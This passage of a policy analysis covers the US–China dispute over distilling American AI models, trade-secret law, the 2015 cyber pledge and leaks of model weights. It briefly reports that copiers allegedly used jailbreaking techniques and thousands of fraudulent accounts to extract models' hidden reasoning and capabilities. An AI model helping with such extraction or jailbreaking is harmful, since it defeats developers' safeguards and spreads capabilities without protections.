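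### Are weights and answers trade secrets?

In the Chengdu talks of July 2026, Chinese officials did not rule out action against distillation that amounts to IP theft, so it matters what the law counts as theft. Article 39 of TRIPS protects information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who took reasonable steps to keep it secret. WTO members must let the owner stop others from acquiring or using it "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A footnote gives breach of contract and breach of confidence as examples.

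Unpublished weights pass this test easily. Tishler (2026), a trade-secret lawyer, writes in the survey *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that they "comfortably satisfy" the equivalent American criteria. Someone who breaks into a server or bribes an employee to get them has plainly acquired them improperly. Weights that the developer has published are no longer secret.

A model's answers are much harder to protect, since the developer lets paying customers see and publish them. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, an article on European law, calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat answers available to thousands of users as confidential. Copyright does not help much either, because it protects expression rather than the skill a distiller wants to copy, and American law gives no copyright to text without a human author.

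A developer could argue instead that the secret is the model's ability as a whole, which the distiller reconstructs from thousands of answers. The distiller could reply that this is reverse engineering, meaning working out how a lawfully obtained product functions by studying it. The US Supreme Court accepted reverse engineering as fair in 1974, and federal trade-secret law now expressly permits it. European law also permits it unless a contract forbids it. TRIPS does not mention it, which leaves members room to differ.

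The best precedent for developers is *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 American appeals court ruling. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes in four days from a public website that drew on a secret database. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the court held that taking them on a scale no human could manage might still be improper. In 2024, after a second trial, the appeals court upheld a finding of misappropriation. A distiller also uses software to collect answers in bulk from a secret model. But each quote came straight from the database, while a model's answers don't reproduce any of its weights, which I think weakens the comparison a good deal.

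A trade secret claim is stronger where a copier extracts something the developer hides from every customer. Some developers, for example, do not show the full reasoning their models produce before answering. In its April 2026 memorandum, the White House accused copiers of "using jailbreaking techniques to expose proprietary information" (quoted in Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). Jailbreaking means wording requests so that a model ignores its restrictions. Hidden reasoning obtained that way is at least a plausible trade secret.

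Terms of service give developers a simpler claim, for breach of contract, which does not depend on secrecy. Under the Article 39 footnote, a breach can also make acquiring a secret improper, but it cannot make a public answer secret. According to Tishler, it is an open question in American law whether breaking a ban on training competing models defeats the reverse-engineering defence. The contract also binds only the customer who accepted it, so the developer may have no contract with the company it wants to sue if that company got the answers through a reseller or built on a published model that somebody else distilled.

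Even against a customer, a developer would have to show how the customer used its model's answers. The customer could say it used them only to check its own model, which looks much the same from outside as training on them. Industry habits may matter too. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said that using other AIs to check one's own was standard practice. If most developers use each other's models this way, it becomes harder to call it contrary to honest commercial practices.

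By late 2026 American courts had not decided the central question. The closest case began in February 2025, when OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, accused a Canadian rival of extracting its model's hidden instructions by questioning it. The rival replied that anyone could have asked the same questions. According to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claim but kept its contract claim. It withdrew the suit in October 2025 after another company bought the rival.

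Other rulings bear on parts of the problem:

- In March 2026 a federal court in California held that federal copyright law does not displace Reddit's contract and tort claims against Anthropic over AI training, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District Of California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims* (2026). It sent the case back to a state court without deciding who was right. The ruling went against Anthropic, but the same reasoning would help it sue distillers for breach of contract.
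- In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used secrets from former xAI staff, Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports. A developer might face the same difficulty against a company that used a distilled model without knowing its origin.
- In autumn 2026 a federal appeal court ruled against a defunct startup that had used material from Westlaw, a legal research service, to build a competing product. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges went out of their way to say it was not a generative AI case. Human editors had also written the Westlaw material, so copyright protected it.

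Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) suggests that charges of unauthorised computer access may fit better than trade-secret charges, since the copiers allegedly opened accounts under false pretences. Such charges would punish how the copiers gained access, regardless of what they learned, but American prosecutors could rarely arrest anyone in China.

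The United States could in theory take the matter to the WTO. But TRIPS binds governments, so Washington would have to show that Chinese law fails to protect developers, and a Chinese company's conduct would not be enough evidence. China's law already covers trade secrets, and the Douyin ruling suggests that its courts will protect a model's parameters. If a panel ruled for the United States, China could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases because Washington has blocked appointments to it. The EU could get a final ruling through the substitute appeal scheme, but it has far fewer frontier developers to protect.

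## The US–China dispute over distillation, 2024 to 2026

No treaty forbids distillation and no court has settled when it amounts to theft, so American companies and officials have relied mainly on public accusations. The dispute is a difficult case for both accounts of compliance because the two governments do not agree that a rule exists.

### Accusations from February to July 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that others were distilling their models. OpenAI told Congress in a memo that the Chinese company DeepSeek was distilling its models. Lawfare reported that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models.

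Anthropic made the most detailed allegations. On 23 February it alleged that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, each consisting of one request and the model's answer. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The laboratories used Claude for different purposes. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that it could reward its own model for good ones. It also had Claude rewrite politically sensitive questions in a form that censors would accept. Anthropic thought this was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from banned subjects. Moonshot concentrated on coding, data analysis and operating a computer, and MiniMax on coding and the use of software tools.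 Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic wrote that it had traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the account records, so outsiders could not verify the attribution.

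The White House joined the dispute on 23 April with a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate and work out best practices with them, according to Security Management. The government would also "explore" ways to hold those who copy American models accountable. The Next Web noted that President Trump and President Xi were due to meet three weeks later. The day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent Beijing a formal message.

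These warnings do not seem to have discouraged anyone. In a letter of 10 June to two senators, Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Euronext, the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, so it began the day before the White House memorandum and continued for six weeks after it. It averaged roughly 640,000 exchanges a day and collected more exchanges than the three earlier campaigns combined.

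In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On 21 July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". According to Fedasiuk, he said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make K3. He did not explain how the government knew, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Moonshot acknowledged on its website that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's best model.

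The two governments also discussed distillation in person that month, in Chengdu. Chinese regulators defended it as a standard technique and made a vague offer to act against outright theft. Their reply is known only from one American official, who spoke to Reuters. China's internet regulator did not respond to the agency's questions.

### The September advisory and Beijing's reply

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns", a phrase from its title as the NSA announced it. The agencies alleged that since late 2024 DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word) from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They called distillation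 "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

The advisory is far more detailed than the April memorandum, listing which American models each company went after and when. Moonshot, for example, allegedly distilled 18 of them, and Z.AI allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. The agencies judged that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" (quoted in Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*) and that Beijing had tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it.

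China's commerce ministry denied the allegations the next day and accused Washington of a double standard. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, added that the agencies had provided no evidence. That is an exaggeration, since the agencies listed models and dates that could be checked, but the records needed to check them belong to American companies and intelligence agencies. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the charges as an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

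### The Reuters review

The Reuters review of Chinese documents, which AsiaOne published on 17 November, approached the subject from the Chinese side. The documents range from academic papers and patents to job advertisements, and they include more ambitious projects than the Shanghai Jiao Tong University experiment with 10,750 examples:

- In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers and then trained smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on them.
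- In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem. They trained a smaller model to make such plans itself.

Chinese companies also develop software that automates distillation, and specialist workers prepare the material. Reuters concluded from this that distillation in China had grown from academic experiments into ordinary industrial practice.

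The review does not confirm the American accusations. The papers describe researchers training small models on answers from American ones, and GPT-4o was nearly two years old when the Meituan paper came out. None of this shows that a leading Chinese model depends on distillation, or that its developer used false accounts. The government documents encourage distillation but, according to AsiaOne, do not tell companies to distil American models.

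The papers name the American models that the researchers used, which suggests that the researchers did not think they were stealing. The laboratories that Anthropic accused of distillation, however, hid their identities. Some of that secrecy has an innocent explanation. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese company would have to hide its identity even to use Claude for ordinary work. The stronger evidence of distillation is therefore the pattern of the requests, which came in enormous numbers and covered a few narrow skills.

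### What the copying costs

The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would have cost the copiers roughly $0.5 million to $0.8 million. This estimate assumes that each exchange produced 2,000 tokens of output, or 32 billion in total, and that the copiers paid $15 to $25 per million output tokens, a plausible range for a strong model.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Output at 2,000 tokens each | Cost at $15–25 per million tokens |
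|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | $4,500–7,500 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | $100,000–170,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | $390,000–650,000 |
| Alibaba (April to June 2026) | 28.8 million | 58 billion | $0.9–1.4 million |

The estimate depends most on the assumed length of each answer. The agencies alleged billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, which would fit an average of about that length, but long coding tasks can produce much more. At 10,000 tokens each, the February total rises to between $2.4 million and $4 million. The estimate also excludes any reseller's markup and the cost of the question text, the staff who wrote the prompts and the chips that trained the student model.

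Building the teacher model costs far more than collecting its answers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and developers have spent more on later models. Even compared with the GPT-4 figure, the answers cost less than 1 percent as much on the main assumptions and no more than 4 percent as much on the higher ones.

DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million persuaded many people that a strong model could be built cheaply. The agencies objected that this figure excludes data obtained through distillation, a point that The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* highlighted. But buying that data would have added little to the total, since even a hundred times as many exchanges as Anthropic counted would have cost DeepSeek at most about $0.75 million. If the agencies are right, the main cost missing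 from the $5.6 million is the money that American companies spent building the models that answered.

### What distillation delivers

The most useful thing a distiller can collect is the model's reasoning, the working it writes out before it answers. Anthropic tested how much this adds by training models on the output of its own Claude Opus 4.8 and scoring them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair. A model trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4 percent of them, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8 percent, according to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes a copy weaker, but the model trained on summaries still repaired most of the faults. The experiment does not show how much distillation itself contributed, since that depends on how well the student did before it was trained on Claude's output.

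Kratsios and the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers have pointed to the same weakness in distillation. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios argued that foreign companies' gains from it may not last as detection improves. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. A company that wants to keep up through distillation has to query each new generation of models, which gives their owners repeated chances to refuse.

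A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this, calling distillation one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in being believed, as does Anthropic, which supports chip controls. Anthropic has argued that rapid Chinese progress makes those controls look useless only to people who overlook how much of the progress came from American models.

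Fedasiuk thinks Washington overrates the importance of distillation, even though he favours sanctions against companies that use it to copy models. He attributes the efficiency of R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, mainly to a change in reinforcement learning (training by reward). He also credits Moonshot with developing its own method for coordinating many AI agents on a task. The agencies allege that DeepSeek used American models to generate training data for R1. Both claims about R1 could be true, since a laboratory can apply its own training method to data generated by another company's models.

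Some American developers with no need to hide it have also trained models on rivals' answers, so distillation alone cannot be what distinguishes Chinese developers. Just Security, which wants strong penalties, acknowledged that the scale of the campaigns shows the answers are valuable, but that public evidence does not show how central they are to any one laboratory. The clearest sign that they matter is the delay to Z.AI's flagship model, which a source blamed partly on better safeguards. Distillation looks like an important shortcut for companies that could already build good models, but it remains unproven as the main cause of their progress.

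The gap between open-weight and closed models is now small. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The two figures come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable. One possible reason for the longer lag in cybersecurity is that American developers restrict answers about hacking, so distillers have fewer to learn from.

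If Washington is right that distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress, and American developers keep distillers out, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen during 2027. The Chinese models on sale in December 2026 probably learned from answers that their developers collected before American defences improved.

### Spread after publication

Anyone could download Kimi K3, including companies that had never queried Claude. By the time officials accused Moonshot of copying Fable, American developers were already using the model. In April, the chairs of two House committees had opened an inquiry, partly into Chinese models inside products that hundreds of thousands of American programmers use every day.

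Chen and Li cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. In those figures, Chinese models were used more than American ones each week for 19 weeks in a row, up to 6 September. The figures probably overstate Chinese models' share of the whole market, since many customers of American companies buy from them directly, but they show how quickly people start using a published model.

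Anthropic's stated worry is mainly about safety. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), it argues that developers have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities, which could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It alleges that Zhipu (also called Z.AI) distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the danger does not depend on its motives. Criminals can get an open-weight model that finds software flaws whether its developer distilled it or trained it from scratch.

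### Companies shut the door

By October Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of their first attempt. It estimated that its new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent, though it measured this itself and called the evidence early. No technical defence will stop every distiller.

Refusing distillers also costs a company money, because they are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful" revenue on trillions of tokens of traffic. At the prices assumed above, each trillion tokens would bring in $15 million to $25 million if all were output, and less if many were input. Anthropic also wrongly blocks some honest customers' requests, fewer than one in a thousand by its own estimate, and it charges for blocked requests.

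More troublingly, the agencies recommended in their advisory that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way to find out.

If one company blocks distillers, they may move to a competitor, as Anthropic has warned. Developers could warn one another about suspicious accounts. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already do some of this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but Bloomberg reported in April that they shared little because they were unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other. The Just Security article, whose author works for a group that has asked the antitrust authorities for guidance, cites a 2014 statement in which those authorities assured companies that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to sharing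 information on cybersecurity.

### Washington hesitates

A presidential memorandum in June told senior defence and intelligence officials to help companies protect their models from theft and copying, Government Executive (2026) reported. Congress has considered several bills, and the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act goes furthest. Just Security explains how it would work:

1. Within 180 days, the government would have to identify the foreign companies that extract American models and the businesses that supply them with fraudulent accounts.
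2. It would publish a list of the offenders and report on them to Congress every year for three years.
3. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add each one to the Entity List.
4. The president could also freeze an offender's property, but would not have to.

Supporters see the president's discretion as an advantage, because he could threaten a company and then relent if it stopped copying. *AI Distillation Attacks*, published by IAPS, an American policy institute, called for more specific ways to hold copiers accountable and for tying this to their access to chips. Earlier sanctions suggest that both have a point, since a threat has to leave room for relief but loses force if officials keep postponing it.

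Other proposals are milder. In October a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced a bill that would have the government write guidance for companies on distillation attacks, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). A second October bill would bar federal agencies from using Chinese AI models, and the Senate's draft defence budget would bar the Pentagon from using models made by ten named companies or derived from those models. These bans would slightly reduce the reward for copying by shrinking the market for copies.

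None of this had led to a penalty for distillation by the autumn. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not put any Chinese laboratory on the Entity List for distillation. A month later, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the model theft bill and the government to use the list.

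Sanctions would also hurt Americans. Many US companies have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and nearly 200 startups asked the government not to cut off access to them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in July that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that cost less than American ones. Cloud companies worry about the cost of screening customers. David Sacks, a prominent adviser to Trump on AI, suggested that companies' own defences might make government action less urgent, according to Zhou. Beijing has promised countermeasures, which gives an administration that wants a trade truce another reason to wait.

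### The charge of double standards

China's complaint about American hypocrisy has three parts, and they are not equally strong.

Beijing points out that American companies distil too, as Elon Musk's testimony about xAI showed. The American agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, and Kratsios distinguished small-scale, open distillation from covert campaigns aimed at proprietary technology. The distinction is reasonable, but the American government has so far applied it only to Chinese companies, and no US official has proposed sanctions on xAI.

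In July China's commerce ministry claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. This complaint is weaker than Anthropic's, because Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to build on, and someone who uses a published model as its licence allows has not deceived anyone. Anthropic says its copiers used false accounts to get something it had refused to sell them.

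The strongest part of the case against the American complaint concerns how American developers got their own training data. They collected much of it from the open internet, and writers, artists and media organisations are suing them for using it without permission or payment. Reddit accuses Anthropic in a lawsuit of breaking its website's rules to gather training text, which resembles what Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories did to Claude. American developers say that learning from public text is fair use. A Chinese distiller could make a similar argument about model answers that thousands of customers can see.

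The merits of these arguments affect whether other governments would support a norm against distillation, though they will not decide whether companies stop distilling. A rule that protected the output of AI companies but not the people whose writing trained their models would be hard to present to Brazil or India as a matter of principle. A narrower rule against fraud would avoid much of this difficulty.

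### Unclear rules and cheap copying

Several features of the dispute fit the managerial account. There is no agreed line between ordinary distillation and theft, and American lawmakers have had trouble drawing one. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, describes the objection that the model theft bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. These terms differ between companies and can change at any time, so they are a poor basis for federal sanctions. Critics also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company on the proposed list, and not to rely on what AI developers tell it.

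They would define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with the systematic extraction of a model's abilities. Fedasiuk draws nearly the same line. This definition might even suit Beijing better than the present American charge, because Chinese officials could condemn false accounts without conceding that a model's answers are secret or that distillation is wrong.

A clearer rule would help honest researchers and make accusations easier to judge, but it would probably do little to stop the large campaigns. People who open thousands of accounts under false names know the seller would refuse them if it knew who they were. Alibaba's alleged campaign began two months after Anthropic publicly explained what it considered illicit, and it continued for six weeks after the White House endorsed the complaint. Weak state capacity does not explain much either. The agencies accuse Beijing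 of tolerating the campaigns, and Chinese officials in Chengdu did not ask for help in policing them.

The enforcement account, in which cheating lasts as long as the cheater gains from it, better explains why the copying persisted. The gain is large, because about a million dollars' worth of answers can save a laboratory much more expensive work. Detection is fairly likely, at least for campaigns on this scale. But for most of 2026 copiers lost almost nothing when detected, because they kept all the answers they had collected and replaced the accounts they lost.

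Copying from Anthropic fell when the company reduced what distillers could collect, even though Beijing had not changed its position on the rule and Washington had not punished anyone. This supports the enforcement account, although the effective measure was the seller's refusal, not government retaliation. The support is limited because the 90 to 99 percent figure covers only one company's models, and the distillers may have turned to others.

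The American developers are now in much the same position as members of an export-control club. Each wants the others to turn distillers away but loses paying customers when it does so itself. Any member of CoCom could block a sale at its weekly meetings, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have to consult their lawyers before they can compare lists of suspicious accounts.

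## Theft of model weights and the 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

A company can refuse to sell its model's answers to a distiller, but that does not stop a thief from copying the weights. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to help its own industries, a pledge that covers stealing weights for that purpose. No court, inspector or penalty enforces it. Chinese hacking of American companies fell steeply around the time of the pledge, but three years later American officials said that China was breaking it.

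### How Washington got the promise

In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant published evidence that Unit 61398 of the Chinese army had been stealing from companies for years. Beijing denied it. A few months later Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying made it harder for Washington to press its complaint. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking six American organisations in nuclear power, metals and solar energy. These were its first charges against foreign officials for this kind of crime. None of the five has stood trial.

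In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the property of anyone who stole trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. By late August, newspapers were reporting that the administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. On 16 September, a week before Xi's state visit, Obama told business leaders that the measures would show "this is not just a matter of us being mildly upset". China reportedly arrested a handful of hackers at American request before Xi arrived (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015, *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*). As of that report, three weeks after the visit, the Treasury had not yet used the order against anyone.

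According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold a high-level dialogue twice a year, and set up a hotline for stalled cases. These arrangements fit the approach of Chayes and Chayes because they rely on regular talks to press each side to comply.

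Rollins and colleagues thought Xi had appeared to accept, for the first time, the American distinction between spying for national security and spying for profit. The pledge does not restrict spying for national security. It therefore required little of the United States, which said it did not steal secrets for its companies, and a good deal of China.

G20 leaders endorsed the rule in November 2015. China made similar promises to Britain that year and to Australia in April 2017.

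### What FireEye counted

The fullest public evidence on compliance is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, the American security company that had bought Mandiant, reviewed its records from early 2013 to mid-2016, which came from breaches it had investigated, customer networks it monitored and alerts from its products. It counted a compromise each time an outsider got into a victim's network remotely. It linked compromises to groups through clues such as the language settings in the hackers' software and the hours they worked.

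FireEye found 262 compromises, 182 of them at American organisations, by 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives a monthly high of more than 70 compromises in April 2014 and a low of fewer than five in May 2016. FireEye was tracking 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but between September 2015 and June 2016 it saw only 13 break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

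The monthly figures count intrusions in progress, so one that lasted a year appears twelve times. If every compromise had lasted a month or less, the average would have been under seven a month, so the peak must include many long-running ones. Part of the fall may therefore reflect companies removing intruders who had been inside for years, rather than fewer break-ins.

The data for the latest months, which matter most for judging the pledge, are also the least reliable. Mandiant reported that the typical victim in 2015 took 146 days to discover a breach, so many intrusions from spring 2016 would not yet have come to light that June. Late discovery cannot explain the decline during 2014 and early 2015, though, because those cases had had a year or more to surface.

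Some hacking continued after the pledge. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, although FireEye did not see any data being taken. One group had entered an American software company in 2012 and packaged files on navigation projects in 2014. It returned in early 2016 and looked at files on the same work. Navigation software has both military and commercial uses, and FireEye admitted that it could not firmly classify such cases without seeing what happened to the data. The pledge forbids theft only if the thief intends commercial advantage, so a case like this may or may not violate it.

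### What American officials said

In early 2016, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told senators that it "remains to be seen" whether the pledge would moderate Chinese economic espionage, according to Washington Free Beacon's *DNI*. By June, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be keeping its word. Clapper's successor told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2017) that volumes of activity were "significantly lower" than before September 2015. He attributed this assessment to private-sector experts, so it adds little independent support to counts like FireEye's.

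The tone changed in March 2018, when the US Trade Representative concluded a Section 301 investigation of Chinese practices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tricks of the Trade*, the investigation found, among other things, that Chinese intrusions into American networks to obtain business information were unreasonable and burdened US commerce. The trade office also said that China had violated the 2015 agreement.

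In July, the State Department was still saying that it was watching China's compliance and might seek more dialogue (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). By November, the U.S. Trade Representative's office was reporting that the theft had become more frequent and more sophisticated since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*.

That month Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency, who had recently been the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, but he also told Reuters that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015. Both can be true, because an agreement that forbids all commercial theft can greatly reduce it and still be broken.

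In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, over hacking by a group known as APT10, and said that the hacking violated the 2015 commitment. It alleged that they had worked with a regional bureau of China's Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, in campaigns from about 2006 to 2018. If so, the group kept hacking after the pledge. On the same day, Britain accused China of breaking its promises to London and the G20, SecurityWeek reported.

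### Why the intrusions fell

The decline was under way more than a year before Xi made the pledge, so the pledge cannot have started it. As in the IMF debate, a government that expects to make a promise may start keeping it early. That could apply to the summer of 2015, when NDTV says the decline was steepest, but hardly to mid-2014, when no such promise was expected.

Exposure and the threat of punishment fit the timing of the decline better than the pledge does. The decline began in earnest just after the indictments of May 2014, and it was steepest when sanctions were reported to be coming. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, credited both his company's 2013 report and the indictments. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the sanctions threat "seemed to have worked", but it also asked whether Beijing was holding back only to ensure a smooth summit. FireEye likewise thought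 officials might have arranged the drop just before the summit to avoid bad publicity.

China's own reforms are the most serious rival explanation for the fall in hacking. Xi was centralising the armed forces and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private ends, and a hacker who sold stolen designs on the side would have been an obvious target. FireEye gives this explanation considerable weight. But the biggest change, the creation of a Strategic Support Force that took over the army's cyber units, came on 31 December 2015, after most of the fall. The anti-corruption campaign began early enough to have contributed.

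The hackers may also have just become harder to detect. After a report exposed one group's favourite tool in late 2014, the group brought in replacements designed to avoid detection. A writer for the Council on Foreign Relations later argued that Beijing had always meant to continue hacking and had only "intended to stop getting caught". The 2014 charges concerned an army unit whose methods Mandiant had described in detail, while the 2018 charges concerned people working with the Ministry of State Security.

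These explanations may all be partly right, and nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much each contributed. The timing suggests that exposure and threats were the main cause of the change, and that Beijing used the pledge to settle the dispute. The pledge also allowed Britain and the United States to quote a promise Xi had made in person when they accused China of hacking in 2018. Beijing accepts the rule against commercial hacking but denies breaking it, whereas in the distillation dispute it denies that any rule exists.

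The pledge lost force as the threat behind it became less specific. The twice-yearly dialogue met a few times and lapsed after 2017. The 2018 tariffs responded to a long list of complaints, including hacking, so China had no reason to think that reducing hacking alone would bring relief. In December 2018 the administration dropped a plan to sanction Chinese organisations that had benefited from the APT10 hacking because it feared upsetting trade talks, according to Miller Politics' *U.S. Charges China Intelligence Officers Over Hacking Companies and Agencies*, a reposted news story. If the enforcement account is right, pledges should weaken in this way when attention moves elsewhere.

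The managerial account can also explain part of the trouble. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) called the norm frail and blamed its ambiguities for a grey zone in which non-compliance is difficult to establish. FireEye doubted that the 72 groups were all under the same degree of state control, since they ranged from soldiers and contractors to patriotic volunteers and criminals. A government might sincerely promise restraint but be unable to make all of them comply. Xi's reforms would have reduced that problem, but tighter central control also helps a government direct its hackers. FireEye described the resulting threat as "less voluminous but more focused".

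### What the pledge says about weights

Government hackers who took unpublished weights to help a Chinese company would plainly breach the pledge. Several other ways of losing weights fall outside the wording or near its edge:

- An intelligence service steals a model for its own use, for instance to find flaws in foreign computer systems. The pledge permits spying for national security.
- An employee walks out with the file. Whether this counts as "cyber-enabled" is arguable.
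- A company hires hackers without the government's knowledge. The state has promised only not to support such theft knowingly.

Theft by an intelligence service is the most troublesome case, because a frontier model has many uses. A service could take the weights for a military reason and pass them to a company a year later, and investigators would then have to prove what it had intended when it took them. A stronger pledge would ban the theft of certain models for any purpose. Neither government is likely to want that, since each spies on the other and would have to give up stealing models that might become militarily important.

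### What is known to have leaked

No government is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. The known leaks came through people with legitimate access and involved models that the developers had already shared with outsiders.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall them, and within days hobbyists were running the smallest version on a laptop. That July, Meta itself published the weights of the next generation.

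In January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a model called Miqu, which performed suspiciously well. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an older Mistral model. Mensch did not demand its removal and half-jokingly suggested that the uploader credit Mistral. The company is not known to have taken the leaker to court.

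The closest thing to a spying case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. He was indicted in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files he stole described the chips and software Google uses to train and run large models in its data centres, not the models themselves. He began copying them in 2022, and Google did not find out until late 2023. American authorities could punish him because he was in California, but a foreign government's hackers will seldom be in the United States.

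The American accusations of 2026, including the September advisory, have been about distillation. Officials who knew of a stolen model might mention it, but they might equally keep quiet to protect their source.

The absence of known thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying the weights leaves the original file in place, a victim has commercial reasons to say nothing, and a government that used a stolen model only inside its intelligence service would leave few clues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer initially sees a 30 percent chance that some government has stolen frontier weights, and a one-in-five chance that the public would have learned of such a theft by now. Hearing of no theft should lower the observer's estimate only to about 26 percent.

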